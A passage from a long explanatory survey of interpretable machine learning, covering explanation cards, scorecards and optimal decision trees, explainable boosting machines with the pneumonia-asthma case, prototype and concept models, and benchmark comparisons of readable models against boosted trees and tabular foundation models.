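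Real data can also create obstacles. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that identify part of a case, such as a fragment of a molecule, as enough to guarantee its classification. No fragment can guarantee a molecule's classification if the whole molecule also occurs inside a larger one with a different classification. In a standard collection of enzymes, only 2.2% of the cases block such explanations, but removing these obstacles would require relabelling 82% of the collection.

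### Explanations with a stated range

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the positive results to propose that a company attach a card to its explanation, stating where the explanation holds. In the paper's example, a lender rejects an applicant with no savings and suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks, the currency in the old data. According to the card, this advice still holds if the applicant saves more, provided they don't open a checking account. Changing jobs could also alter the result. For the loan model, the card would add "as long as you keep your steady income", a condition missing from the counterfactual alone.

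The card for SHAP is for a doctor who wants to know how a patient's age affects a predicted risk of heart disease. Similar patients may have similar SHAP values for age that rise as age increases, while this patient's predicted risk would fall if only their age increased, because the contributions of other inputs change too. The card therefore shows how far the prediction can move. Günther and colleagues proved that if each SHAP value in a region depends almost entirely on its own input, the model is close to additive there. SHAP is then easy to interpret because the model itself is simple in that region.

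Some cards will show that an explanation is useless. The lending example is also an easy case, because its model is a single decision tree, whose splits show exactly where each decision changes. With a large neural network, the lender would have to prove that the advice holds throughout a region, and the largest region for which it could prove this might be too small to help anyone.

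## How do intrinsically interpretable models work, and how readable are they?

Explanations of a single decision tree are easy to check. Developers of intrinsically interpretable models try to secure this advantage before training by restricting the model's form, for example to ten questions or to small whole-number points. They then search for the best model of that form. The resulting model shows exactly how it reaches its output, but it can still be too long to read, and people can read it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

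### Scorecards

A scorecard gives a few points for each condition, and the user adds them up. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of a stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes has 3 points, which corresponds to a risk of 5.9%.

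A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Other scorecards start as an ordinary regression, and someone then scales and rounds the weights. Rounding can seriously distort the score. For example, three inputs with weights of 0.4 should together add 1.2 points, but they add nothing because each weight rounds to zero.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid rounding by searching the whole-number scorecards directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

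average loss + C × number of inputs with non-zero points,

where the points must come from a small range such as −5 to 5. With 20 inputs there are about 7 × 10²⁰ ways to assign the points, far too many to try. The program instead calculates the lowest total that any scorecard in a whole region of possibilities could reach, and discards the region if it has already found a better scorecard elsewhere. Once it has dealt with every region, it has proved that no permitted scorecard does better on the training data. Ustun and Rudin call this proof a certificate of optimality. If the best scorecard is still too inaccurate, the developer knows that the restrictions are to blame and not the search.

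The loan decisions need only one point for a steady income, one for low debt, and a threshold of two. Real scorecards often turn one question, such as the applicant's age, into several conditions. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) therefore adds a limit on the number of questions, which probably matters more than the number of conditions to the person filling in the form.

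### Sparse trees and rule lists

Most programs build a decision tree from the top, choosing at each step the question that helps most right away, and don't reconsider it later. In *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) object that nobody can tell how far such a tree is from the best one. Their program, GOSDT, minimises the error plus a penalty of λ for each leaf. Like RiskSLIM, it discards any partly built tree that provably can't beat the best one found so far.

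The loan example shows how building a tree step by step can go wrong. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the tree only has to predict the decision. A tree with one leaf refuses everyone and is wrong about a quarter of applicants, for a total of 0.25 + λ. Adding only a question about debt leaves the error rate the same and adds a second leaf, so the total rises. A program that added a question only when it reduced errors would stop at one leaf. With questions about both debt and income, the tree has three leaves and no errors, for a total of 3λ, which is lower than the one-leaf total whenever λ is below 0.125. Most step-by-step programs use a finer measure than the error rate and would find this tree, but they can miss good trees on harder data. On a classic test problem, Rudin and colleagues show a 16-leaf tree from the older algorithm CART next to a nine-leaf tree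 from GOSDT.

A rule list is a tree in which only one branch continues after each question. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, which finds the best rule list and proves that it is the best. For data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules that predict another offence within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The list predicts no new offence for everyone else. A reader can see at once that the first rule covers only men, so a US lender could not use it.

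The order of the rules in a rule list affects the reasons people get. A lender could use the list "refuse if debt is high; otherwise refuse if there is no steady income; otherwise approve". An applicant with high debt and no steady income would be refused under the first rule, so the refusal letter would mention only debt. They could pay off the debt, apply again and be refused for lacking a steady income, which was already true the first time. The lender can prevent this by checking the later rules too, but the list doesn't do this automatically.

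People seem to find smaller trees easier to understand. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which users rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable. Among trees with the same number of leaves, they preferred deeper ones. Rudin justifies small models by claiming that people can handle only about seven things at once.

### Additive models

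An additive model with pair terms has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs, which can be drawn as a heat map. The function g converts between the sum and the scale of the outcome, for example between points and a probability.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves with small decision trees. According to *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the software, training cycles through the inputs. The program starts from a constant, fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only the first input, adds a fraction of that tree to the model, and moves on to the next input. After many rounds, it adds up all the trees for each input to get one curve. It then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. *Domain-informed explainable boosting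 machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies EBMs to ground movement in earthquakes, adds that the program shifts every curve so that its average is zero. Otherwise, a higher curve and a lower constant could give the same predictions. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how EBMs also average several models trained on different samples of the data, which makes the curves more stable.

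In the loan example, the program starts from the average score of 45. The income curve adds 20 points for a steady income and subtracts 20 without one, and the debt curve adds or subtracts 15. This is the same as

score = 10 + 40 × I + 30 × D.

| Steady income | Low debt | Black-box score | Additive score | Decision under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20 | 10 | refuse |
| yes | no | 40 | 50 | refuse |
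| no | yes | 30 | 40 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 90 | 80 | approve |

LIME also produced this formula as an approximate explanation of the black box. If the lender adopts the formula as its model, the explanation is exact, because the formula is now the model being explained. The lender loses nothing if it uses the score only to approve or refuse loans, but the differences between the two models' scores matter if it also uses the score to set interest rates.

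A pair term would remove them, but only by making the same 10-point corrections as the third boosted tree. The refused applicant's minus 10 is no easier to explain in a heat map than in a tree. The original formula, which gives 40 points for having both advantages, describes the same function in different terms. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) mentions a procedure that "purifies" such models. It moves everything that one input can account for out of the pair terms and into the curves. Every analyst then gets the same description, though it may not be the one an applicant would find clearest.

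### Reading reasons from lost points

With an additive model, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points on each input from the maximum possible for that input. The applicant with a steady income and high debt lost no points on income and 30 on debt, so the refusal letter gives high debt as the reason. An applicant with high debt and no steady income lost 40 points on income and 30 on debt, so the letter lists both, with income first.

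With an additive model, the lender still has to choose what to compare the applicant with, a choice that also affects SHAP. In SCHUFA's new score, someone who applied for two accounts or credit cards in the past year gets 44 points. That is 73 fewer than the maximum of 117, but only 38 fewer than someone who applied for one. The commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing with people who narrowly passed, which avoids giving reasons that most approved applicants share. The points for each input, however, don't depend on the other inputs. Low debt is worth 30 points to every applicant, so the refused applicant can add 30 to 50 and see that 80 is enough.

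Checking whether a reason is sufficient is also easy. With high debt, the most anyone can score is 10 + 40 = 50, so high debt guarantees a refusal. Pair terms complicate this sum because one input can appear in several of them. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) merges terms that share inputs into blocks and treats each block as a unit. Its algorithm then finds the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision. If the blocks stay small, the number of difficult calculations grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

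### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the team also trained a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

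In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing problems early and go to hospital sooner. Hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low.

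The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. It could have corrected that pattern, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but nobody knew what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received faster treatment, which would have made them look safe to send home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate model whose weight for asthma anyone could find and change.

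Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model with pair terms on data from the project, covering 14,199 patients. The model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and 10 for pairs, which the program selected from 1,035 possible pairs. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which the original team had missed. The graph for heart rate revealed a fault in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 because the hospitals had coded every rate in that range as 0.

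The asthma term is easy to remove because the model adds its terms separately and each averages zero. Removing it leaves the other 55 terms unchanged and doesn't push predictions up or down overall. An expert can also redraw the graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In a neural network, the effect of asthma is spread over weights that also affect how other inputs are used, so there is no single part to remove. Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training, because related inputs such as wheezing could then absorb some of the pattern, where it would be harder to spot.

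A post-hoc method might also have caught the problem. Someone could have switched the asthma input on and off for each patient to see how the network's prediction changed, then done the same with the other inputs. The readable model's clearer advantage is that people could correct it, though they had to guess the right correction. The records contain few if any asthma patients who went without fast treatment, so nobody can tell from the data how high the risk would be without it. Deleting the term treats asthma as neutral, which the doctors also thought was wrong. Caruana points out that an insurer that only wants to forecast deaths under current care should leave the term in.

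### Correlated inputs

The curves of an additive model are hard to interpret when inputs overlap. In the earlier example, the lender's records show savings for exactly the people with low debt. The lender can split the 30 points for low debt between debt and savings in any way, and the model will fit the records equally well. But the split changes the score of an applicant with a steady income and low debt but no savings, a combination that doesn't appear in the records.

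| Points for low debt | Points for savings | New applicant's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 80 | approve |
| 15 | 15 | 65 | approve |
| 0 | 30 | 50 | refuse |
| 60 | −30 | 110 | approve |

Someone reading the last model would correctly conclude that it counts savings against an applicant, but they couldn't tell from this whether savers repay their loans.

An EBM would end up close to the second row, because training alternates between the two inputs in small steps. *InterpretML* gives this as a reason for the rotation. Rotating prevents extreme results like the last row but can't show which input matters. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) warns that more than one term can explain the same variation, which makes the model less stable and harder to interpret. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature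 Dominance* (Charran and Das Mahapatra, 2023) describes EBMs with false interactions between redundant inputs, and others in which one input dominates all the pair terms.

One remedy is to assess overlapping inputs together, as *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) proposes. If importance is the average size of an input's contribution, ignoring its sign, debt scores from 0 to 30 across the four models, while debt and savings together score 15 in all four. A refusal letter could likewise list debt and savings as one reason.

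Some features of a curve may also be due to chance. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether retirement, a change in treatment or noise was responsible. Analysts usually estimate such uncertainty by retraining the model many times. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate error margins for the curves without the repeated training. It replaces the sum of trees with a moving average, whose statistical behaviour can be worked out mathematically.

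### Too many terms

Caruana and colleagues' second model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. A doctor who spent one minute on each term's graph would need 74 hours to look at them all, and could easily miss a pattern like the one for asthma.

The researchers instead sorted the terms by their contribution for one patient at a time, and reported that usually fewer than 100 mattered. For one high-risk patient, the top six were drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of its treatment. Together they added 1.54 points, which multiplies the odds of readmission by more than four. A doctor would understand this list quickly. For another patient, the top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last six and in the last three. A stay in the last three months counts in all four, so the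 same reason appears four times. Sorting makes a large model usable for single decisions, but someone checking it for unfair treatment still has to read thousands of graphs.

Developers can restrict the model further. Laub and colleagues give each input and each pair of inputs its own small neural network, then add penalties and constraints that remove unimportant terms, smooth the curves and force some curves to only rise or only fall. A lender could use the last constraint to ensure that a higher income never lowers a score. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) trains a full EBM first and then has experts remove or add terms, even though this may make the final model less accurate.

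### Prototypes and concepts for images

A single pixel means nothing to a reader, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. In 2018, Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues proposed a network that compares patches of a picture with stored patches, called prototypes. For a photograph of a bird, a prototype might be the head of a particular sparrow. The network measures how similar each patch of the photograph is to each prototype, and the score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest real patch from a training photograph, so that users can look at it.

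The sum is readable, but the similarities come from a deep network that compares lists of numbers rather than pictures. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that barely visible changes to a photograph could make a prototype of a head match a bird's belly. Ordinary image compression could also change the similarities. A user who sees two matching heads may assume that the shape of the beak counted, when the network was responding to something no person would notice. In 2025 Jon Donnelly and colleagues introduced a way to remove a bad prototype and get another accurate model almost immediately. This helps when a prototype looks wrong, such as a patch of background, but not when it looks right and the network matches it for the wrong reason.

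Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use words instead of patches. For an X-ray of a knee, one network estimates concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and a second model grades the arthritis from those estimates alone. The two parts can train together by minimising

error in the outcome + λ × error in the concepts.

A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see how the grade changes.

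The concepts can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose a lender's network reads scanned bank statements and estimates "steady income" as a number between 0 and 1. It could learn to output 0.93 for applicants with low debt and 0.91 for those with high debt. Both numbers mean "yes", but the second model, which makes the lending decision, can use the difference to reject applicants who score 0.91. The rejection letter would then cite income when the real reason was debt. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this leakage in 2021 by predicting whether handwritten digits were odd or even from concepts unrelated to the answer.

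If the lender passes on only a yes or no for each concept, most of this hidden information is blocked, but accuracy can fall when the list of concepts is incomplete. The first network also remains a black box, so an applicant can learn that it found no steady income, but not what in the statements produced that result.

### Training cost

Proving that a model is optimal takes time. On artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 inputs, RiskSLIM found a good scorecard in nine minutes and the best one in almost four hours. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that GOSDT took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree program. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but predicted new cases slightly less well, so the best tree for the training data isn't always the best one to use.

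A lender that retrains once a year can wait four hours, but the limit on size is more of a problem. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical range for optimal trees at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs. A credit file can quickly exceed that number of inputs, because every possible cut-off for income or debt counts as a separate one.

Babbar and colleagues' program, SPLIT, optimises only the first few questions of a tree and chooses the rest step by step. Few questions remain near the leaves, so a poor choice there does little harm. SPLIT is more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods and loses almost no accuracy. It can also approximate the Rashomon set, the set of all trees nearly as good as the best one. An expert could then pick the most sensible tree from that set.

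EBMs take longer to train than single trees, but the time is manageable. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained one on a standard income dataset in 240 seconds with the default settings and in 26 seconds after tuning, with about the same accuracy.

### Causes in the world

None of these models shows what would happen if somebody intervened. Angelino and colleagues warn that people can't use their rule lists to make policy, partly because the lists aren't causal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* adds that an additive model's graphs would change if the model were retrained with a correlated input added or removed. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) applies this to asthma. If a missing input closely correlated with asthma were added, the retrained model would probably show asthma raising the risk. An obvious input to add would be the treatment each patient received, but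 a hospital doesn't know the treatment when it decides whom to admit.

The same limit applies to the refused applicant's 30 lost points. If they pay off the debt with money borrowed from a relative, their score rises from 50 to 80 while their finances stay the same.

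## Do interpretable models match the accuracy of black boxes?

A lender that requires an interpretable model rules out many others, one of which might predict repayment better. How much accuracy the lender loses depends mainly on the data. On credit records and many other tables about people, a good additive model is almost as accurate as boosted trees. On some tables of physical measurements, its errors are a quarter to a third larger. Large pretrained networks are now more accurate than both on most tables, though researchers have measured only small gains on consumer credit data.

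### Two views of the trade-off

The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests (averages of many decision trees), argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a similar diagram, in which the methods that predict best are the hardest to explain.

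Rudin objects that the diagram's axes have no numbers and that it isn't based on any dataset. She claims that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or missed payments. Her claim also assumes that someone has prepared the data carefully, for example by turning a list of payment dates into "months since the last missed payment".

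Rudin adds that people who can read a model notice and correct faults in the data, so the readable model may end up more accurate than a black box. The pneumonia model's flat curve for heart rate exposed such a fault.

### COMPAS and the FICO records

Rudin's best-known evidence is the three-rule list for Broward County, which predicted new offences about as accurately as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found much the same in 2018 with records of 7,214 defendants from the county:

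| Model | Inputs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | 2 (age and prior convictions) | 66.8% |
| Support vector machine, a more flexible method | 7 | 65.2% |

COMPAS is a weak comparison because its designers wrote it by hand, while the interpretable models were trained on Broward County's own records. The support vector machine is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same data as the regressions, and it was no more accurate than they were. All four models are wrong about a third of the time, so these records probably contain little extra information that a more complex model could use.

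Rudin's team entered a readable model in FICO's 2018 challenge, an additive model with two layers. It scores each group of related inputs and then combines the scores. The team reported accuracy comparable to that of the black boxes it had tried, and FICO gave the team a special award. The winning team, from IBM, also submitted a readable model, a short set of rules.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) later tested 16 prediction methods on the same FICO records. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad borrower a higher risk than a randomly chosen good one. The EBM reached 0.799 after tuning, XGBoost 0.797 and logistic regression 0.786. The best method, a pretrained network, reached 0.801, so it would rank two more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly than the EBM. Results varied by about 0.005 from one test sample to another,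 so the pretrained network, the EBM and XGBoost are practically tied.

### Why a simple model might exist

Breiman also noticed that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs out of 30 for a linear model, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the lowest.

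In 2019 Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr used the effect to argue that accurate simple models are often there to find. They defined the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose this share is r, and the class contains n simple models that are like random draws from it. The chance that none of them is nearly as accurate as the best is then

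(1 − r)ⁿ.

If 1% of all models are near-best and there are 500 simple ones, this chance is only 0.7%.

In 2023 the three researchers and Harry Chen connected the argument to noise, the part of an outcome that the inputs can't predict. In the loan example, suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and a rule is correct when it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Without noise, everyone with both a steady income and low debt repays, and no one else does. With noise, 90% of people with both repay, as do 48% of those with only one of the two and 30% of those with neither.

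| Approve applicants with | Correct without noise | Correct with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both advantages | 100% | 66% |
| A steady income | 75% | 65% |
| Low debt | 75% | 65% |
| At least one advantage | 50% | 64% |

There are 16 possible rules. Without noise, the best rule is 25 percentage points more accurate than the next best. With noise, four rules are within two points of each other, and two of those need the answer to only one question. The lender could stop asking about debt and lose one percentage point of accuracy.

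Noise also leads analysts to switch to a simpler class of models, because they see complex models do well on the training data but badly on new cases. In the simpler class, the share of models that perform nearly as well as the best one tends to be larger.

The argument makes it plausible that a simple, accurate model exists for a given dataset, but doesn't prove it. Simple models are not a random sample, and on some problems they all perform badly. The ratio is also hard to calculate for a large class of models. As a practical check, Semenova and her co-authors suggest that a simple model is worth searching for if several very different methods reach about the same accuracy. The search may still find a model whose inputs nobody understands.

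Models with nearly equal accuracy can also treat the same person very differently. The rule that uses only income is one point less accurate than the best rule, yet it approves every applicant with a steady income and high debt, while the best rule refuses them all.

### What a restriction can cost

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy approached the question in 2020 by treating interpretability as a restriction on the models a program may choose from. If H is the set of all models and I the readable ones among them, then

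lowest error in I ≥ lowest error in H.

Limiting a lender to interpretable models can't improve the best model available to it. But the lender gets the model that fits its own sample of past borrowers rather than the best one available, and the larger the set of models, the easier it is to pick one that fits the sample by luck. The trained model's error is therefore the lowest error in the set plus the error added by choosing with limited data. Restricting the set can raise the first part and reduce the second. An interpretable model may be more accurate than a black box when both are trained on 500 past cases, and less accurate when they are trained on 500,000. Dziugaite and her co-authors conclude that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may or may not appear.

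On one kind of problem, more data would never help a readable model. *Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI, describes a test with eight yes-or-no inputs in which the label depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. Knowing seven of the inputs gives no information about the label, so an additive model, even with pair terms, could do no better than a coin toss. Two of the company's own networks were right 95.4% of the time, the highest rate possible because the testers had flipped 5% of the labels at random. Real-world labels rarely depend so completely on interactions between inputs, but many depend on them to some degree.

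### Comparisons across many datasets

In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues published the largest direct test of additive models. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables, in 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This means that high accuracy doesn't always require a black box, which is a weaker claim than saying that the two kinds of model are equally accurate. One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, had helped develop one of the additive models.

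*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 tables, but compares the methods only with each other, so it can't show whether they are less accurate than black boxes, or by how much. Its results are more useful for choosing an interpretable model. On the 137 tables where the task was to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually came first, and a table's characteristics predicted fairly well which method would win. On the 79 tables with a yes-or-no outcome, the ranking changed from table to table and those characteristics were little help in predicting it.

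Loan default is a yes-or-no outcome, so a lender predicting it would have to try several interpretable models. If it tried only logistic regression, it could easily overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by not using a black box.

### The TabArena leaderboard

Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after discarding duplicates, artificial data and tables with fewer than 500 training rows, among others. The task is to predict a category in 38 of them and a number in the other 13. The leaderboard still accepts new models.

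TabArena compares models in pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A model with rating A should beat one with rating B in a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning 91% of the time, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, printed the full leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The tuned EBM had a rating of 1,220, which implies these win rates:

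| Opponent | Its rating | EBM wins, all data | EBM wins, categories | EBM wins, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 83% | 80% | 98% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 52% | 56% | 35% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 34% | 40% | 14% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1.4% | 2.3% | under 0.1% |

The EBM matches XGBoost when both use default settings but falls behind when both are tuned. It is weakest at predicting numbers. The last column is only a rough guide because it covers just 13 such datasets, and "under 0.1%" means that the EBM would almost never win.

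Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. It reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the remaining labels without further training. Such models are now well ahead of tuned boosted trees, which were the standard choice for years. According to *Seldon TFM family*, the leaderboard had grown to 109 entries by 16 November 2026, and another foundation model, LimiX-2-1016, was in first place with a rating of about 1,998. The EBM, at its October rating, would win about 1% of comparisons with LimiX-2-1016.

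TabArena doesn't test Rudin's claim exactly as she makes it. Erickson and colleagues used the columns largely as they found them, and they acknowledge that preparing the inputs better could change the ranking. The leaderboard also has no scorecards or short decision trees, so it can't show how much accuracy a model with only ten questions would lose. Each EBM entry is an average of eight copies, but the result is still an additive model that people could in principle read.

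The datasets also differ from lending because Erickson and colleagues chose only tables where a random split into training and test cases makes sense, whereas a lender trains on past borrowers and predicts future ones. BeyondArena, a related benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tables where the test cases come from a later period or from new groups. The results that Cheng and colleagues printed include linear models but no EBM. Based on the ratings, a tuned linear model would beat tuned XGBoost 22% of the time on BeyondArena and 10% of the time on TabArena. The benchmarks use different tables, so this difference may have nothing to do with time, but the results give no sign that complex models have a larger advantage on such data.

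### How large the differences are

An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that beat XGBoost by 0.001 on every dataset would have the same rating as one that halved XGBoost's errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report each model's average gap from the best method on each dataset. This gap is 21% for the tuned EBM, 18% for tuned XGBoost, 35% for the tuned linear model and 4% for the foundation model Kumo-Tabular. By this measure, the EBM is much closer to XGBoost than to Kumo-Tabular.

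The averages combine very different datasets. Erickson and colleagues published results for each dataset in 2025, before the latest foundation models. The last column below gives the best result from any single method, without combining differently tuned versions of it. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for RMSE, which measures the typical size of an error.

| Data | Measure | Linear | EBM | XGBoost | Best |
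|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.801 |
| Serious late payment (GiveMeSomeCredit) | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.979 |
| Use of coupons by drivers | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.851 |
| Health insurance expenses | RMSE | 6,085 | 4,500 | 4,523 | 4,500 |
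| Noise from an aircraft wing section | RMSE | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| Protein structure | RMSE | 5.19 | 4.23 | 3.39 | 2.91 |

On the three consumer credit datasets, the EBM is within 0.002 of XGBoost and within 0.005 of the best method. A lender that replaced boosted trees with an EBM would probably not notice a difference in its losses. Logistic regression does worse, especially on credit card default, so the lender's choice of interpretable model matters.

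The EBM's error is 36% larger than XGBoost's on wing noise and 25% larger on protein structure. This fits the argument about random noise, because chance affects physical measurements less than it affects whether someone repays a loan. An additive model with pair terms will miss part of any remaining pattern that involves more than two inputs at once.

Data about people can involve interactions too. Whether drivers use a coupon probably depends on the combination of the kind of shop, the time of day and who is in the car, and the EBM is well behind on the coupon data. On the bankruptcy data, the EBM beats XGBoost but is clearly behind TabPFNv2, an early foundation model.

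Newer foundation models might also widen the accuracy gap on credit data. Neuralk-AI's Seldon ranks in the top three on six of TabArena's eight finance datasets, but *Seldon TFM family* doesn't report its margins over other models. There may be little left to gain on the FICO records, because many different methods have scored within a few thousandths of each other.

### Using foundation models to build readable ones

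A foundation model is harder to explain than most black boxes because each prediction depends on all the labelled rows in its input. Some researchers instead use one to train a readable model.

In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the foundation model TabPFN to choose the interactions for an EBM. Their method, TabDistill, gives TabPFN a table of data, then applies a post-hoc method to each case, hiding different sets of inputs to see which combinations affect the prediction. It counts how often each combination appears and passes the most frequent ones to an ordinary EBM, which learns its curves and interaction terms from the original data. Given enough noisy loan records, TabDistill should pick out the combination of income and debt.

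Using a post-hoc method this way avoids the usual concern that explanations may misrepresent the model. If the method picks the wrong combinations, the EBM predicts less accurately, but the reasons given to an applicant still come from the EBM's own calculation.

Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 79 tables, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 inputs. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, with 1 as the best rank. For predicting numbers, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for the EBM's built-in procedure. They also ranked the resulting EBM against five other models on a set of tables with numerical outcomes. TabPFN came first with an average rank of 1.6, followed by the EBM with 2.3 and XGBoost with 3.3.

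The EBM beat XGBoost at predicting numbers, which seems to contradict TabArena. But these tables are very small, and restricting the model should help most on small tables. Like Elo ratings, average ranks don't show the size of the gains. TabDistill can also select combinations of three inputs, which an ordinary heat map can't show. One of the researchers, Rich Caruana, helped develop EBMs.

Another approach changes the foundation model itself. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the network's last step with a weighted average of past outcomes:

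prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i repaid and 0 otherwise, and the weights are larger for borrowers whom the network treats as similar to the applicant. If three past borrowers had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the third defaulted, the predicted chance of repayment would be 80%. Miftachov and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of existing foundation models on 55 datasets. They measure how easy a prediction is to inspect by how many past cases effectively share the weight, since nobody can check an average over thousands of people.

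The loan applicant could see which past borrowers influenced the prediction, but not why the network treats them as similar. Prototype networks for images have the same limitation. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* also describes GAMformer, a foundation model from 2024 that takes a table as input and directly produces the curves of an additive model. A lender could take its reasons from those curves, although the network that produced them would remain opaque.

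### Images and text

Rudin's claim about simple models excludes images and text. Chaofan Chen and colleagues' prototype network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks at identifying 200 species of bird from images. The best version of Pang Wei Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models was wrong about 20% of the time on the same birds, compared with 17 to 18% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. These losses are modest, but the comparison favors the interpretable models because part of each design is still a black box.

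A linear model for text can give every word a weight that people can read, and it works reasonably well for tasks such as sorting messages by topic. But it ignores word order, so it gives the same score to "not bad, good" and "not good, bad". No fully readable model comes close to a large language model at answering questions or summarising a document.

### The likely cost by type of data

| Data | Readable option | Likely loss of accuracy |
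|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit and similar records | Additive model | Almost none against boosted trees; small against the foundation models of 2025 |
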